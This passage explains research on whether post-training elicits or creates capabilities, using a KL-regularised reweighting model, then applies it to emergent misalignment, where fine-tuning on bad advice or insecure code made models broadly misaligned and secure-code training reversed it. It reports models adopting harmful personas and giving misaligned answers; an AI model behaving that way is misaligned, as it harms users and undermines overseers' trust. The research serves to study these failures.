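Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, try to define the difference in terms of the probabilities a base model gives to its answers. What they call capability creation corresponds to teaching. Let $p_0(y\mid x)$ be the base model's probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $q(y\mid x)$ the probability after post-training. They describe post-training as a search for the $q$ that minimises

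$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[E(x,y)\big]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0)$$

The energy $E$ is low for answers that the training signal favours. In reinforcement learning, it is the negative of the reward. The second term penalises distance from the base model (KL is the average of $\log(q/p_0)$ over answers drawn from $q$), and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In physics, free energy combines energy and entropy in a similar way, hence the name of the approach. The solution is

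$$q^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;p_0(y\mid x)\;e^{-E(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Post-training of this kind multiplies each of the base model's probabilities by a factor and then rescales them.

A large change in behaviour can therefore come from reweighting alone. Suppose the base model gives harmful answers one time in 10,000. If training gives these answers a reward advantage of $4.6\beta$, their share rises to about 1%. At $9.2\beta$ it is half, and at $13.8\beta$ about 99%. But if the base model's probability of giving a harmful answer is exactly zero, no finite reward can raise it.

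Language models give almost every text a probability above zero. Li and Liu therefore replace strict possibility with accessible support, the set of behaviours a model can practically produce with limited sampling, search and optimisation. They distinguish four cases.

| Behaviour in the base model | What post-training has to do |
|---|---|
| Common in ordinary answers | Make it more reliable |
| Rare, but present among many attempts | Make it common |
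| Reachable only through a chain of unlikely steps | Add search, tools or feedback on the intermediate steps |
| Outside the model's support | Supply new information or a different learning process |

Elicitation covers the first two rows. The last two require training to extend what the model can reach, whether through demonstrations or rewards. Li and Liu argue that comparisons between demonstrations and rewards often miss this distinction, because demonstrations can come from a stronger model or a search, and rewards may only select answers the base model already gives.

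This distinction depends on accessible support, which Li and Liu describe as a diagnostic concept with no unique way to estimate it. By the equation alone, nearly any fine-tuning would count as reweighting, because for fine-tuning on demonstrations they choose the energy so that the solution equals the demonstration distribution. This is possible whenever the base model gives every demonstrated answer some probability.

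The equation also treats each prompt separately. Nadaf sampled 400 answers from the original Qwen model to ordinary test questions and found none misaligned, but the same model might readily give such answers if asked to play a villain. If fine-tuning ties an existing persona to the assistant role, answers that were already common when the model was asked to play that persona become common on ordinary questions too. That counts as elicitation only if the test of the base model includes trying different prompts.

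### Latent or quickly learned

A sceptic can object that a latent ability may look the same as one the model learns quickly. For example, 295 pieces of bad advice were enough to cause broad misalignment, which could have been either. The concept of accessible support doesn't resolve this, because it counts anything the model can learn within a limited amount of optimisation as accessible. Raising that limit would reclassify some taught abilities as elicited.

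The objection is weaker if the restoring data lack the necessary information, as in the Wikipedia test. Wang and colleagues found a similar result when they reversed emergent misalignment. Training on insecure code had made GPT-4o misaligned, and training it on 120 examples of secure code reduced the share of its answers that were misaligned to 0.1%. Those examples didn't show how to answer the other test questions, so the model must have kept its earlier way of answering them.

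The same argument shows less about how the misalignment arose. The model's knowledge of what a hostile ruler would say must come from data other than the bad advice, but that doesn't show that the model had a harmful persona before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning could instead have taught it a simple rule, such as "choose the harmful answer", that draws on the same knowledge. Pretraining would supply the knowledge either way, but fine-tuning would elicit the disposition if the persona already existed and teach it if the rule was new.

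The strong effects of single features are evidence for a ready-made persona, but other results fit that explanation less well. Wang and colleagues found that different harmful datasets produce different mixtures of bad behaviour, none of which matches the effect of any single feature. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. It appeared after the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task. If strengthening an existing persona were the easiest way to learn that task, one would expect misalignment to appear earlier.

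A fairer test would compare how much bad advice it takes to make this model broadly misaligned with how much it takes for a model whose pretraining lacked the relevant text, which O'Brien and colleagues removed in the case of biology. If a model pretrained without villains, manipulation and mockery needed far more, that would be good evidence that the disposition came from pretraining. If it needed about the same amount, the rule is probably just easy to learn. The pretraining text would be difficult to filter, because the sarcasm features respond to irony in writing on almost any subject. A model that had never read about cruelty also might not recognise which advice was harmful.
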